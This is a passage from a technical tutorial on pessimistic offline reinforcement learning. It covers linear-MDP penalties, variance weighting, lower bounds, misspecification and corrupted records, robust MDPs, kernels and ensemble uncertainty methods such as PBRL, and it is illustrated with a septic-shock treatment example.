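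The log must also be long enough for the variance estimates to be accurate everywhere. One of the thresholds on K is of order H¹²d/κ⁵. Since κ is at most 1/d, the septic-shock problem, with d = 50 and H = 6, would need at least 3 × 10¹⁹ patients, before multiplying by a constant of 9,216 and a logarithmic factor. With the 1,804 patients in half of the actual log, even the smaller term in the bound, 2H⁴√d/K, is about 10, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 6.

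The last condition is √d > ξ, where ξ is the largest possible value of

| r + V(s′) − E[ r + V(s′) | s,a ] | / σ_V(s,a)

over all functions V between 0 and H, all states and actions, and all possible next states. Here σ_V is the standard deviation of V(s′), with a floor of 1. The Bernstein bound gives a radius of order max{√d, ξ}, because a single extreme outcome can matter more than the typical noise.

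This condition depends on ξ, the maximum of the ratio, so rare outcomes count, although Yin and colleagues consider it mild because Chebyshev's inequality implies that the ratio is rarely large. If V equals H in a next state that occurs with probability 1/H² and 0 elsewhere, its variance is just under 1 and the ratio reaches almost H. The condition therefore requires d > H² in the worst case. The septic-shock problem satisfies this, with d = 50 and H² = 36. A problem with daily decisions over a year would need more than 133,000 features.

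### Comparing with a fixed reference

Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, found a gap in VAPVI's proof. The proof applies the Bernstein bound to V̂ₕ₊₁ as if it were a fixed function, although V̂ₕ₊₁ depends on the main half of the log. The weights σ̂² have the same problem, because the variance half is used to estimate the variance of a function that came from the main half. The proof would be sound if the data at different steps were independent, which they are not when the log consists of whole patient trajectories.

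They repair the argument without the full cost of the grid over possible value functions. Ridge regression is linear in its targets, so the error for V̂ₕ₊₁ splits exactly into

(error for V⋆ₕ₊₁) + (error for the remainder V̂ₕ₊₁ − V⋆ₕ₊₁).

The best policy's value function V⋆ doesn't depend on the log, so the ordinary self-normalised bound applies to the first part, with a radius of order √d·H. The remainder does depend on the log and still needs a grid, but the grid adds little to the radius if the remainder's values are small. The algorithm doesn't need V⋆, which appears only in the proof.

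In the earlier example with 100 patients and 1,000 possible next states, every state had a true value of 1, so the error for V⋆ was just the ridge shrinkage. The 0.45 error in the targets came entirely from the remainder, which was −0.5 in visited states and −1 elsewhere. With 100,000 patients, each state would have about 100 visits and V̂ would be about 0.99 everywhere. The remainder would then be around −0.01, too small to affect the targets much.

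The method needs coverage because V̂ stays far below V⋆ in states that the log doesn't cover, however much other data arrives. Xiong and colleagues assume independent trajectories and κ > 0, and prove that V̂ lies within order √d·H²/√(Kκ) of V⋆ in every state. The remainder becomes negligible once K exceeds order d²H²/κ.

The resulting algorithm, LinPEVI-ADV, is PEVI with β reduced by a factor of about √d. With 50 features, this shrinks the penalty about as much as having 50 times as many patients would. If the feature map takes only M different values, a refinement replaces √d in the bound with √(log(2H²M/δ)), where δ is the failure probability. For the same 50 features, with M = 1,000, H = 6 and δ = 0.05, the factor falls from 7.1 to 3.8.

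LinPEVI-ADV+ adds the variance weights. It first runs LinPEVI-ADV in full on one half of the log and estimates the variances from the resulting value functions. It then runs the weighted regressions on the other half, so the weights are independent of the data used in those regressions. Its bound has the same main term as VAPVI's but does not require the steps to be independent.

| Method | Penalty multiplier | Covariance matrix | Coverage needed for the bound | Order of the smallest K | Same, for d = 50, H = 6, κ = 1/50 |
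|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEVI | dH | unweighted | none | none | none |
| LinPEVI-ADV | √d·H | unweighted | every direction | d²H²/κ | 4.5 million |
| LinPEVI-ADV+ | √d | weighted | every direction | d²H⁶/κ | 5.8 billion |
| VAPVI | √d | weighted | every direction | H¹²d/κ⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

All entries omit constants and logarithms. When the log is smaller than its threshold, LinPEVI-ADV+ may give every transition the same weight. To avoid overestimating the variances, it subtracts a correction of order dH³/√(Kκ) before applying the floor. For half of the septic-shock log, this correction is about 1,800, while no variance can exceed 9, so the floor would set every σ̂² to 1. To weight transitions differently with a log of this size, an analyst would have to drop the correction and would lose the guarantee.

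Xiong and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √d Σₕ E_π⋆[√(φᵀW⋆ₕ⁻¹φ)] when K is above order d⁴. This bound uses the average width, so it is larger than the one from Yin and colleagues, and it matches the guarantee for LinPEVI-ADV+ up to logarithmic factors. It doesn't rule out a smaller loss on problems where the width of the average feature is much smaller than the average width.

### Faster rates when the best action is clearly better

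In all the lower bounds so far, the difference between good and bad actions can shrink as the log grows. In a given hospital, that difference is fixed. Let Δ be the smallest positive difference in value between the best action and another action in the same state, over all states and steps.

In a one-step problem, the loss x from a decision is then either zero or at least Δ, so x ≤ x²/Δ. If the usual argument gives x ≤ B/√k after k patients, then x is at most B²/(Δk), which shrinks much faster as k grows.

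*On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives upper and lower bounds that depend on Δ, but only for tabular problems with independent trajectories. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang, Yin et al., 2022) extends gap-dependent bounds to linear MDPs and allows clinicians to react to earlier results. Its algorithm, BCP-VI, runs PEVI on the first patient, then on the first two, and so on up to all K. Each run may choose only actions the behaviour policy could have taken in that state. For each new patient, BCP-VI draws one of the resulting policies at random.

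The log must cover one best policy, but not every direction. Let q be the lowest probability with which the behaviour policy visits any state–action pair that it can reach at a given step. The loss is then at most of order

d³H⁵ / (q³ΔK),

up to logarithms. No algorithm can do better than order H²/(qΔK) in the worst case if q is the same at every step. The dependence on K and Δ is therefore the best possible, up to logarithms, while the dependence on d, H and q may not be.

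Because of its large powers, this bound is smaller than the paper's ordinary 1/√K bound only for logs of more than about 9 trillion patients when d = 50, H = 6, Δ = 0.1 and q = 1/2. That value of q is the most favourable if clinicians use both treatments.

The loss is exactly zero with high probability once K passes a finite threshold, provided that the best actions are unique and that their features in the states the best policy reaches span their features in all states the behaviour policy reaches.

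BCP-VI requires knowledge of which actions the behaviour policy could have taken. A hospital may have this from its treatment protocols. Where these actions are unknown, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues suggest estimating the behaviour policy from the log and replacing the hard restriction to these actions with a penalty for departing from the estimated policy.

### What later work has relaxed

*Pessimistic Nonlinear Least-Squares Value Iteration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) extends the variance weights and the fixed reference to nonlinear functions. For linear functions, its bound has the same main term as LinPEVI-ADV+. Its somewhat weaker coverage condition requires that any two candidate functions that differ substantially somewhere also differ on average over the log. A feature coordinate that is 0 for every possible patient and treatment makes κ = 0 but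 doesn't violate this condition, since no prediction depends on it. A treatment that exists but never appears in the log still violates it. Di and colleagues left open whether bounds of this kind can hold when the log covers only one good policy.

The 2025 survey by Yin and colleagues, which shares three authors with the VAPVI paper, still assumes κ > 0 for learning policies in linear MDPs, although it calls single-policy coverage arguably the weakest assumption for learning the best policy's value accurately. Some recent offline methods do not use variance weights. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* uses unweighted ridge regression, and its bound keeps an explicit factor of d.

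Most recent progress on variance weighting has been online, where the learner can collect more data in poorly covered directions. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) solves three weighted regressions for each step in every episode, for an optimistic value, its square and a pessimistic value. Each value estimate changes in only one direction over time, so a variance bound from an early episode remains valid in all later ones. An offline learner has one fixed dataset and must estimate the variances accurately before using them as weights.

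Variance weighting doesn't always match the lower bound. In *robust* linear MDPs, the learner prepares for transition probabilities that differ from those in its data. According to *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), the best variance-weighted method for this problem still assumes full coverage, and its bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √H.

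## When the linear model or the data violate the assumptions

PEVI's guarantee requires a linear MDP, correctly recorded data and an environment that stays the same after data collection ends. Any of these assumptions can fail, and the width √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) usually doesn't reveal the failure.

### Three versions of linearity

*Realisability* is the weakest version. It requires only that the true Q-values are linear in the features, either for the best policy or for every policy. *Bellman completeness* requires the backup of every linear Q-function to be linear. In a linear MDP, the backup of any function at all is linear. The steps of the ridge argument need different versions:

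| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Computing ŵ, Λ and the widths | nothing about the process |
| Bounding the noise for a fixed V̂ | compliance and bounded targets |
| Fitting step H, where the target is the reward | linear Q-values at step H |
| Fitting an earlier step when V̂ is the maximum of a linear estimate | completeness |
| Fitting an earlier step when V̂ also contains the penalty | a linear MDP, in general |

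Realisability guarantees that the linear regression model is correct at earlier steps only if V̂ₕ₊₁ equals the true value function, which an estimate never does exactly. PACLE needs only a form of completeness because its Q-functions contain no penalty.

Che notes that adding features preserves realisability but can break completeness, because more functions must then have linear backups. A linear MDP stays linear, since the new coordinates of θₕ and μₕ can be zero. The earlier example with zero rewards can satisfy both completeness and realisability for all policies without being a linear MDP, although Che describes linear MDPs as the overlap of these conditions.

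### How repeated regression amplifies errors

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that even when every policy's value function is linear in the features and the log covers all feature directions equally, there are problems where any method needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples to estimate one policy's value within a constant error. For d = 50 and H = 6, that is about 244 million samples.

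In their construction with d = 50, each step has 25 ordinary states and one special state, the hub. In an ordinary state, action 1 leads to the next step's hub and action 2 leads to the next step's ordinary state with the same number. Both actions in a hub lead to the next hub. Each ordinary state–action pair has its own coordinate in φ. The hub's feature vector has 1/5 in each of the 25 coordinates for action 1 and 0 elsewhere, so its length is 1. The log contains every ordinary pair equally often and never the hub.

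Linearity makes the hub's value 25 × 1/5 = 5 times the value of action 1 in an ordinary state. Action 1 earns no reward and leads to the next hub, so each hub is worth 5 times the next one. The rewards that make this true are in the hubs, and the log doesn't contain them. If the ordinary states have an average reward of r at the last step, the first hub is worth 5⁶r = 15,625r, which is 1 when r = 1/15,625 and 0 when r = 0. The logged rewards are +1 or −1, so telling these two cases apart takes on the order of 15,625² observations.

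With least squares and 3,608 records per step, the estimate for the last hub has a standard error of about 0.12. At step 5, every record of action 1 uses that estimate as its target, so all 25 coordinates have the same error. The prediction for the step 5 hub sums the coordinates with weight 1/5 each, so its error is about 0.6. Each earlier regression multiplies the error by 5 again, and without clipping it reaches about 370 at step 1. More records at the earlier steps wouldn't help, because their targets all share the error.

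This amplification can't happen in a linear MDP. The hub's transition probabilities would have to be the same linear combination of the ordinary ones, which would give a probability of 5 for reaching the next hub. Because probabilities sum to 1, an error of at most δ in V̂ changes any true backup by at most δ. In the construction, the same error changes the true backup at the hub by δ but the linear prediction by 5δ.

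The hub's width is 0.12 at every step, the same as for the logged pairs, so the width does not reveal the problem. The problem also affects policy learning. If the patient first chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and entering the hub, the best choice depends on whether the hub is worth 0 or 1.

This log couldn't come from whole trajectories, because action 1 would put patients in the hub. Wang and colleagues also prove an exponential lower bound for data from a fixed policy, under a weaker form of realisability. They identify two conditions that avoid this bound, either completeness or a policy whose features stay close to the logged ones. In the second case, if the average φφᵀ that the policy produces one step after the log's decisions is at most Cₕ times the log's average at step h, the bound on the squared error grows with the product C₁C₂⋯C_H. With six factors, that product is about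 3 if each factor is 1.2 and 15,625 if each is 5.

Covering states and actions instead of features is not enough either. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the number of samples needed can grow with the number of states even when realisability holds and the log covers every state-action pair that any policy visits, and that this can happen with only three steps. The proof uses a log that gives a lot of weight to states that are very unlikely in practice. Che's example is a cleaning robot that someone has placed on a shelf. Hospital trajectories don't include states that no patient could reach. For this case, Che cites Tkachuk and colleagues (2024), who show that a number of trajectories polynomial in d and H is enough if the log contains whole trajectories and covers all policies, and realisability holds for all of them. Their method chooses, for each state, how many logged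 rewards to add up before using an estimated value, but it is computationally inefficient.

### When even exact data is not enough

Noise causes the amplification above. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, removes the noise and still finds problems that no learner can solve from a log of reasonable size. The learner sees the exact reward and transition probabilities of every logged state-action pair, and an oracle chooses in advance the best pairs to log. The problems use a discount factor γ instead of a fixed horizon.

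If Q is linear with weights w, a logged pair with features φ and next-step features φ⁺ tells the learner that

(φ − γφ⁺)ᵀw = r.

Each record gives information about the weights in the direction φ − γφ⁺, but Λ counts it as information in the direction φ. With γ = 0.9, φ = (0.6, 0.8) and φ⁺ = (0.667, 0), the difference is (0, 0.8), so the record contains no information about the first weight.

In Zanette's hard problem, the agent can take a fixed reward of 0.5 or choose a vector a of length at most 1 with non-negative entries. After action a, the process continues with probability aᵀv/γ, capped at 1, where v is a hidden unit vector, and otherwise ends. These actions give no reward unless a is very close to v. Near v, one version of the problem gives a small reward at every step and the other gives none, so the value of choosing v is 1 in the first version and 0 in the second. The log must contain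 an action near v to distinguish the two versions, but the oracle has no information about where v is. With d = 50 and γ = 0.99, the lower bound exceeds 10³¹ logged pairs.

An online learner needs only 51 policies. The first 50 each try an action along one coordinate axis, which lets the learner work out v from the transition probabilities, and the last tries v itself. An offline learner with the same 50 records also knows v but can't try it. For a fixed horizon with exact feedback, backward induction from dH well-chosen pairs solves the problem, so this lower bound doesn't apply to the six-step septic-shock case.

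### Approximating only the optimal Q-value

Many practical methods model only Q⋆, the Q-values of the best policy, and assume that the log covers that policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that this approach can fail even if the function class contains Q⋆ and is complete.

In the example, the learner first chooses between two actions with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 + Δ. The better action leads to one of many intermediate states in group B, and the other leads to one of many intermediate states in group A. Group B leads to a final state where action z earns 1. Group A leads to a final state where z earns 0, one of the actions x and y earns 1, and the other earns −2. In the final states, the log contains only action z.

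Under the best policy, every intermediate state is worth 1, so Q⋆ doesn't distinguish the groups. But a learner that can't tell x from y has to play z, which makes group B worth 1 and group A worth 0. The log consists of separate transitions, and there are so many intermediate states that the same one rarely appears both as an outcome of the first choice and as the start of a later transition. Without such a match, the learner can find the better first action only by detecting the difference Δ in rewards, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, or 10,000 for Δ = 0.01. Until then it loses about 0.5, whereas a learner that confuses two actions that differ by Δ usually loses only Δ. A longer version of the example gives a similar lower bound for logs of whole trajectories.

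A penalty doesn't help. The pessimistic values of the two final states are 0 and 1, so their backup differs between the groups, but all four functions in the class give every intermediate state the value 1. In a linear MDP, the features would have to distinguish the groups because the groups have different transition probabilities. The result also doesn't contradict the guarantee of Golowich and Moitra mentioned earlier, which requires completeness for all linear functions.

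Liu and colleagues split the loss into the error in estimating Q⋆ and the difficulty of choosing a policy once only a few candidates for Q⋆ remain. Suppose one candidate gives actions x and y the values 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51. A common rule selects the candidate with the lowest optimal value, here the second, and plays its best action, y. This loses 1 if the first candidate is correct. Playing x loses at most 0.02 whichever candidate is correct.

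The choice becomes manageable if the best action is better than every other by a clear margin, if the set of available features is suitably curved, or if the objective penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy. With such a penalty, Liu and colleagues reduce the number of samples required for a loss of ε from order 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε². Their analysis includes the penalty in both losses and values.

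### Approximately linear models

Suppose the average target is φᵀw + b(s,a), where the mismatch b is at most ζ in absolute value. The ridge prediction then contains the extra error φᵀΛ⁻¹Σφᵢbᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ζ√K times the width, because Σᵢ(φᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ)² is at most φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. Adding the mismatch at the new decision itself gives

|prediction − true backup| ≤ (β + ζ√K) × width + ζ.

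With good coverage, the width is about √(d/K), so the extra error is about ζ(√d + 1), and a longer log does not reduce it. In a process that is approximately a linear MDP, the errors of the H regressions add rather than multiply, so the general theorem allows an extra loss of 2Hζ(√d + 1). For d = 50, H = 6 and ζ = 0.05, this is 4.8 out of a maximum of 6. The mismatch also tends to grow with the horizon. If the transition probabilities are within total variation η of a linear model, b can be as large as about ηH, and the extra loss then grows like H².

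When only Q⋆ is approximately linear, the errors no longer simply add up. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) shows that any algorithm may then need exponentially many samples.

More data can lead to worse decisions when the model is misspecified. Suppose the three-treatment log had 100 times as many patients with the same average results. The self-normalised bound would give a radius of 3.34. The lower bounds would be 0.65 for the combination and 0.68 for drug B alone, so PEVI would give everyone B alone, even though no patient in the log received it. If B works only together with A and is worth 0.1 by itself, this loses 0.62 per patient. The residuals would still look fine, because the model's two weights can match the average results of the two observed treatments whatever the value of the third.

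The closest linear function misses the true values by 0.175 here. An analyst who added the allowance for ζ = 0.175 would get a lower bound of 0.11 for the combination and 0 for the other two, and so choose correctly, but this log contains no evidence about ζ.

### Corrupted records

A mismatch affects many records a little. Corruption, such as a miscoded outcome or deliberate tampering, can affect a few records a lot. If the target of record i changes by cᵢ, the prediction at φ moves by

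cᵢ φᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ ≤ |cᵢ| × (width of φᵢ) × (width of φ).

An altered record therefore does the most damage when its width is large, meaning that few other records have feature vectors in a similar direction. The same formula applies to a miscoded treatment if cᵢ is the difference between the recorded target and the average target for the recorded features.

Suppose 400 patients received drug A and 160 of them recovered, while 15 received drug B and 3 recovered. Each drug has its own feature, λ = 1 and β = 1. The lower bounds are 0.35 for A and, after clipping, 0 for B. If someone changes eight of B's failures to recoveries, B's estimate rises by 8/16 = 0.5 and its lower bound becomes 0.44, so PEVI switches to B. Eight such changes among A's records would move A's estimate by only 0.02.

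One remedy is to enlarge the radius. If the changes cᵢ add up to at most C in absolute value, adding C times the largest logged width keeps the error bars valid. *Uncertainty-weighted regression* needs a smaller addition. It gives each record the weight

ωᵢ = min{ 1, α / (width of φᵢ) }

for a chosen threshold α, and uses these weights in both Λ and the sum of targets. The widths depend on the weighted matrix, so the analyst recomputes weights and widths until they agree. Each altered record then moves the prediction by at most α|cᵢ| times the width of φ, and all of them together by at most αC times that width. It is enough to add αC to the radius.

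With α = 0.05, A's records keep their full weight and B's get a weight of 0.072. B's altered estimate falls from 0.69 to 0.38 and its width rises from 0.25 to 0.69, so its lower bound is 0 again. The weights reduce the radius needed for the guarantee from 1 + 0.25 × 8 = 3 to 1 + 0.05 × 8 = 1.4. The algorithm selects A with or without the weights, but the weights raise A's lower bound from 0.25 to 0.33.

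The regression also discounts rare records that are genuine. B's effective number of observations falls from 16 to about 2, so a good treatment with 15 genuine records would look almost untested. Choosing α = √d/C keeps the allowance at √d, about the order of the noise term when the targets have unit variance. But C is unknown, and the guarantee fails if the analyst underestimates it. Unlike the variance weights of the previous section, which discount noisy targets, these weights discount unusual features.

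### Deployment in a different environment

Even when the log is accurate, the policy may also be used in a different environment from the one that produced it. The vasopressin rule, for instance, came from five Californian hospitals, and patients elsewhere may respond differently. A *distributionally robust MDP* allows for this by assuming that the new transition probabilities lie within some distance of those that generated the log. The goal is then to find the policy with the best worst-case value.

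The usual linear version starts from features that are mixing proportions over d prototype situations. Each prototype's next-state distribution may change separately, by at most ρ in total variation, which means that up to a fraction ρ of the probability can move to other states. Wang, Shi and Chi (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*, show that the worst-case backup of any function V is still linear in φ. The next-value part of the weight for prototype i is

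νᵢ = maxₐ { Eᵢ[ min(V(s′), a) ] − ρ( a − min V ) },

where the average is over the logged environment's next states and a here is a cutoff between the lowest and highest values of V. The formula describes moving probability ρ from the best next states to the worst state.

In the example from the section on variance, patients in one prototype moved to states worth 1.5 or 3.5, and patients in the other moved to states worth 0 or 5, so both averages are 2.5. With ρ = 0.1 and a worst state worth 0, the worst-case averages are 2.5 − 0.35 = 2.15 and 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, so the first prototype is now better.

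The regression therefore predicts the capped value min(V̂(s′), a) instead of V̂(s′). The best cutoff can differ between prototypes, so the learner solves d ridge regressions with the same Λ and takes the i-th coordinate from the i-th solution. These coordinates no longer come from a single fit, and the penalty changes to

β Σᵢ φᵢ √( (Λ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ ).

This penalty is β times the average of the prototypes' widths, weighted by their shares. In the four-transition log, the equal mixture's factor rises from 0.45 to 0.69, because data from the two patients who were equal mixtures no longer reduce its penalty.

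Liu and Xu (2024), in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, independently arrived at the same penalty. They search for each cutoff with a standard numerical optimiser. The formula also uses the lowest value over all states, which is known if the process has a failure state with value 0, such as death.

| Method | Penalty multiplier | Coverage | Order of the loss |
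|---|---|---|---|
| DRPVI (Liu and Xu) | √d·H | every direction | dH²/√K |
| VA-DRPVI (Liu and Xu), with variance weights | √d | every direction | dH·min{1/ρ, H}/√K |
| DROP (Wang and colleagues) | √d·H | best robust policy | dH²√(C/K) |

The table omits logarithms. Its first two rows assume that the log covers all directions nearly evenly, and C in the last row measures how poorly the log covers the best robust policy. The bounds use the largest sum of penalties that policy could incur in any of the allowed environments, so covering it only in the logged environment isn't enough.

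A larger ρ can reduce the dependence on the horizon. At every step, a fraction ρ of the probability can move to the worst state, so differences between states shrink over time. Liu and Xu prove that robust values at step 1 differ by at most (1 − (1 − ρ)ᴴ)/ρ. For H = 6, this bound is 4.7 when ρ = 0.1 and 2.0 when ρ = 0.5, while the range without robustness is 6. Their lower bound has the same form as the guarantee for VA-DRPVI but is smaller by a factor of order √d, and it requires K to exceed order d⁶.

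The method doesn't protect against new kinds of patients. Liu and Xu's coverage condition assumes that the logged and new environments share the same states, and they conjecture that a policy could be arbitrarily bad if new states appear. The analyst must also choose ρ, which can't be estimated from the log, and a large value guards against changes that may never happen.

Describing the possible changes more precisely can avoid excessive caution. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Liu and Xu, 2025) models transitions as a mixture of known patterns with unknown weights, and lets only the weights change. This can exclude transitions that would be allowed if each state and action could change separately. The bound on the loss is of order dH²/√K times a coverage factor for total variation, but contains a term that can grow exponentially in H for Kullback–Leibler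 divergence. The general algorithm needs an exact planner that takes too much computation to run, so the paper also gives two approximate versions.

Another option replaces the fixed limit ρ with a cost. Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, describe this version, for which Tang and colleagues (2025) developed an offline algorithm. The environment may change by any amount, but the objective adds σ for each unit of total variation. It is then worth moving probability away from a state only if its value exceeds the lowest value by more than σ, so the worst-case average is

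Eᵢ[ min( V(s′), min V + σ ) ].

The cutoff is the same for every prototype, so estimating the robust backup requires only one ridge regression per step. With σ = 3 and a lowest value of 0, the two prototypes in the example have values of 2.25 and 1.5.

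## Penalties with learned features and neural networks

Every guarantee so far assumes a given feature map that makes the process linear. When no short list of features does this, one can use a kernel, which amounts to a very long fixed list, or train a neural network to learn features from the logged data. Most of the theory still holds for kernels. The same formulas can be used with neural networks, but the proofs no longer apply.

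### Kernels

A *kernel* k(z, z′) is the inner product of the feature vectors of two state–action pairs z and z′. It measures how similar the pairs are, and we can often compute it without writing the vectors down. For example, we can compute the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2) directly from two lists of measurements and doses, even though its feature vectors, which have length 1, have infinitely many coordinates.

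The section on ridge regression gave the prediction as k(z)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹y, where k(z) lists the similarities between z and the logged pairs, G is the Gram matrix of similarities among those pairs, and y holds the targets. The width has a matching form:

φᵀΛ⁻¹φ = ( k(z,z) − k(z)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹k(z) ) / λ.

To derive the formula, let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the logged features, so that Λ = ΦᵀΦ + λI, and let G = ΦΦᵀ. Multiplying by Λ confirms that Λ⁻¹ = (I − Φᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹Φ)/λ. In the four-transition log, a patient entirely in the second prototype has k(z,z) = 1 and similarities (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) to the logged transitions. The subtracted term is 0.3, which leaves the squared width of 0.7 found earlier.

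With the Gaussian kernel, the width grows with distance from the data. If λ = 1 and 99 logged patients share one state and treatment, the width is 0.10 at that same point, 0.14 at a distance of 0.1 from it, 0.80 at a distance of 1 and 0.99 at a distance of 2.

Jin and colleagues extended PEVI to kernels in their 2020 paper, with a separate fold of patients for each step. They assume that every backup is linear in the infinite feature vector, with weights of length at most RH for some constant R. The radius β can't depend on the number of features, so they replace d with the *maximum information gain*,

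I(n) = max ½ log det( I + Gₙ/λ ),

where Gₙ is the Gram matrix of n state–action pairs and the maximum runs over all ways to pick them. Up to constants, the radius is

β = H√( λR² + I(K/H) + log(H/ξ) ).

With d ordinary features, I(n) is at most (d/2) log(1 + n/(dλ)), so the radius is again of order √d·H. With infinitely many features, the radius depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall, where each eigenvalue measures the importance of one feature. If they fall exponentially, as they do for the Gaussian kernel, I(n) grows only like a power of log n.

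If the kernel's eigenvalues fall like j^(−γ), the radius grows like a power of K, and the bound on the loss shrinks more slowly than 1/√K. With five input measurements and γ = 15, Jin and colleagues' rate is about K^(−0.28) if the log covers the best policy well and the kernel's eigenfunctions are bounded. Halving the bound at that rate takes about 12 times as many patients, compared with 4 times as many at a rate of 1/√K.

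Kernels do poorly when there are many inputs. Two patients with 50 independent standardised measurements are typically at a squared distance of about 100, which gives a Gaussian similarity of e⁻⁵⁰. The uncertainty width for every new patient is then nearly as large as it would be with no logged data. Measuring distance in larger units raises the similarities, but the kernel still treats all 50 measurements as equally relevant. Networks are attractive because they can learn which measurements matter.

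### Widths from a network's own features

The output of a *Q-network*, a neural network that estimates Q-values, is usually a linear function of the activations in its last hidden layer, so those activations can serve as φ. The derivatives of the output with respect to every weight in the network can also serve as φ, because the output is approximately linear in small changes to the weights. Penalties computed from these *gradient features* also reflect uncertainty about the earlier layers, which penalties computed from last-layer features leave out.

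Λ is much larger for gradient features than for last-layer features. A Q-network with 23 inputs and three hidden layers of 256 units has 257 last-layer features, counting the constant, and 137,985 gradient features. Λ would then have about 66,000 entries for the last layer and 19 billion for the gradients, or 76 gigabytes at four bytes each. An implementation that uses gradient features therefore has to simplify Λ, for instance by keeping only the diagonal.

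Both options produce a width that no longer bounds the error. The self-normalised bound needs each logged φᵢ to be fixed before the outcome of record i occurs, but training fits the features to all the outcomes at once. In an extreme case, a large network could memorise all 3,608 targets of the septic-shock log in a single feature. The regression on that feature would have d = 1, zero residuals and tiny widths, but its predictions for new patients could still be badly wrong.

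Λ also goes out of date as training changes the features. Suppose 99 logged records have features (1, 0) and an untried action has features (0, 1). With λ = 1, the width is 0.1 for the logged records and 1 for the untried action. If further training rotates all the features by 30 degrees, the widths under the old Λ become 0.51 and 0.87. A rotation of 90 degrees would swap the original widths, so the untried action would look well covered. Recomputing Λ fixes this, but for 200,000 transitions and the network above, it takes a few hundred times as much computation as one gradient step on a batch of 256.

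Recomputing doesn't help when a network maps an unfamiliar input onto familiar features. Suppose one input is 1 if the clinician starts vasopressin and 0 otherwise, and every logged patient waited. Because the input is always 0, the data never change the weights attached to it. Weight decay, the network's counterpart of the ridge term, shrinks those weights towards 0 until starting the drug has the same features as waiting, and therefore the same width. If 3,608 patients with identical features of length 1 waited, that width is 0.017. In the earlier example with a fixed vasopressin coordinate of 0.7, the width for the drug was at least 0.7 however many patients waited.

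### Disagreement between networks

An *ensemble* can estimate uncertainty without the matrix. It consists of several networks trained on the same task from different random initial weights. Their predictions tend to be similar where the log has many records and to differ where it has few, so the standard deviation of the predictions can replace the width.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that in a linear MDP the spread of an ensemble's predictions estimates the elliptical penalty. Under a Gaussian prior with covariance I/λ and Gaussian noise of variance 1, the elliptical width is the posterior standard deviation of a prediction. If the ensemble members behave like random draws from that posterior, their spread estimates this width. Bai and colleagues prove the result about the posterior but take the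 one about ensembles from earlier work on online exploration.

In a linear model with a fixed V̂, we can work out when the ensemble condition holds. Let each member draw its own weights u from the prior, add fresh noise of variance 1 to every target, and minimise the squared error plus λ‖w − u‖². Its solution has mean ŵ and covariance

Λ⁻¹( Σφφᵀ + λI )Λ⁻¹ = Λ⁻¹,

so the spread matches the width.

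Bai and colleagues' algorithm, PBRL (pessimistic bootstrapping for offline RL), doesn't add this noise. Its networks train on the same records and differ only in their starting weights and their own next-step estimates. In a one-step linear problem with a ridge term, they would all reach the same ŵ, so the spread would be zero. The variant PBRL-Prior adds a fixed random network to each member, which corresponds to drawing u without adding noise to the targets. In the tabular case, the spread would then be √λ/(n + λ) instead of 1/√(n + λ). With λ = 1 and n = 99 records, it is 0.01 instead of 0.1.

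The spread of real networks therefore need not have the same scale as a confidence bound. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the scale depends on the task and corrects it by *conformal calibration*, which sets the size of error bars from errors on held-out data. In offline problems, the held-out data come from the same log, so they can't be used to check the scale for actions missing from the log.

### What PBRL adds to the log

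Subtracting the spread from the Bellman targets was not enough to keep the networks' values reasonable for unfamiliar actions. PBRL therefore also trains on invented records. For each logged state, it samples ten actions from the current policy and sets the target for each to

(the network's current value) − β_ood × (the ensemble's spread),

cut off at 0. The multiplier β_ood starts at 5 and decays to 0.2, while the multiplier for ordinary Bellman targets is only 0.01.

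In a linear model, invented records add φφᵀ terms to Λ, which serve the same purpose as λI. Bai and colleagues prove that the elliptical penalty is then a valid error bar, provided that the invented features cover every direction and each invented target equals the true backup. The algorithm cannot compute that backup, because the log has no outcomes for actions that were not taken, so it substitutes its own target, without a guarantee. The theorem also uses a radius of order √d·H, which is large enough only for a fixed V̂.

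The experiments tested the algorithm on D4RL, a public collection of datasets for simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The main experiments used three walking or hopping robots with five datasets each, ranging from random to expert behaviour, and averaged results over five training runs. Other experiments used a simulated hand that hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball.

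| Method | How it handles unfamiliar actions | 15 locomotion tasks | 12 hand tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR | keeps the policy close to the logged actions | 38.8 | 38.4 |
| UWAC | BEAR, with less weight on uncertain targets | 50.4 | 37.6 |
| MOPO | penalises the uncertainty of a learned model of the dynamics | 53.3 | no workable settings found |
| CQL | lowers the values of all unlogged actions alike | 67.4 | 40.3 |
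| TD3-BC | rewards imitation of the logged actions | 67.6 | 0.0 |
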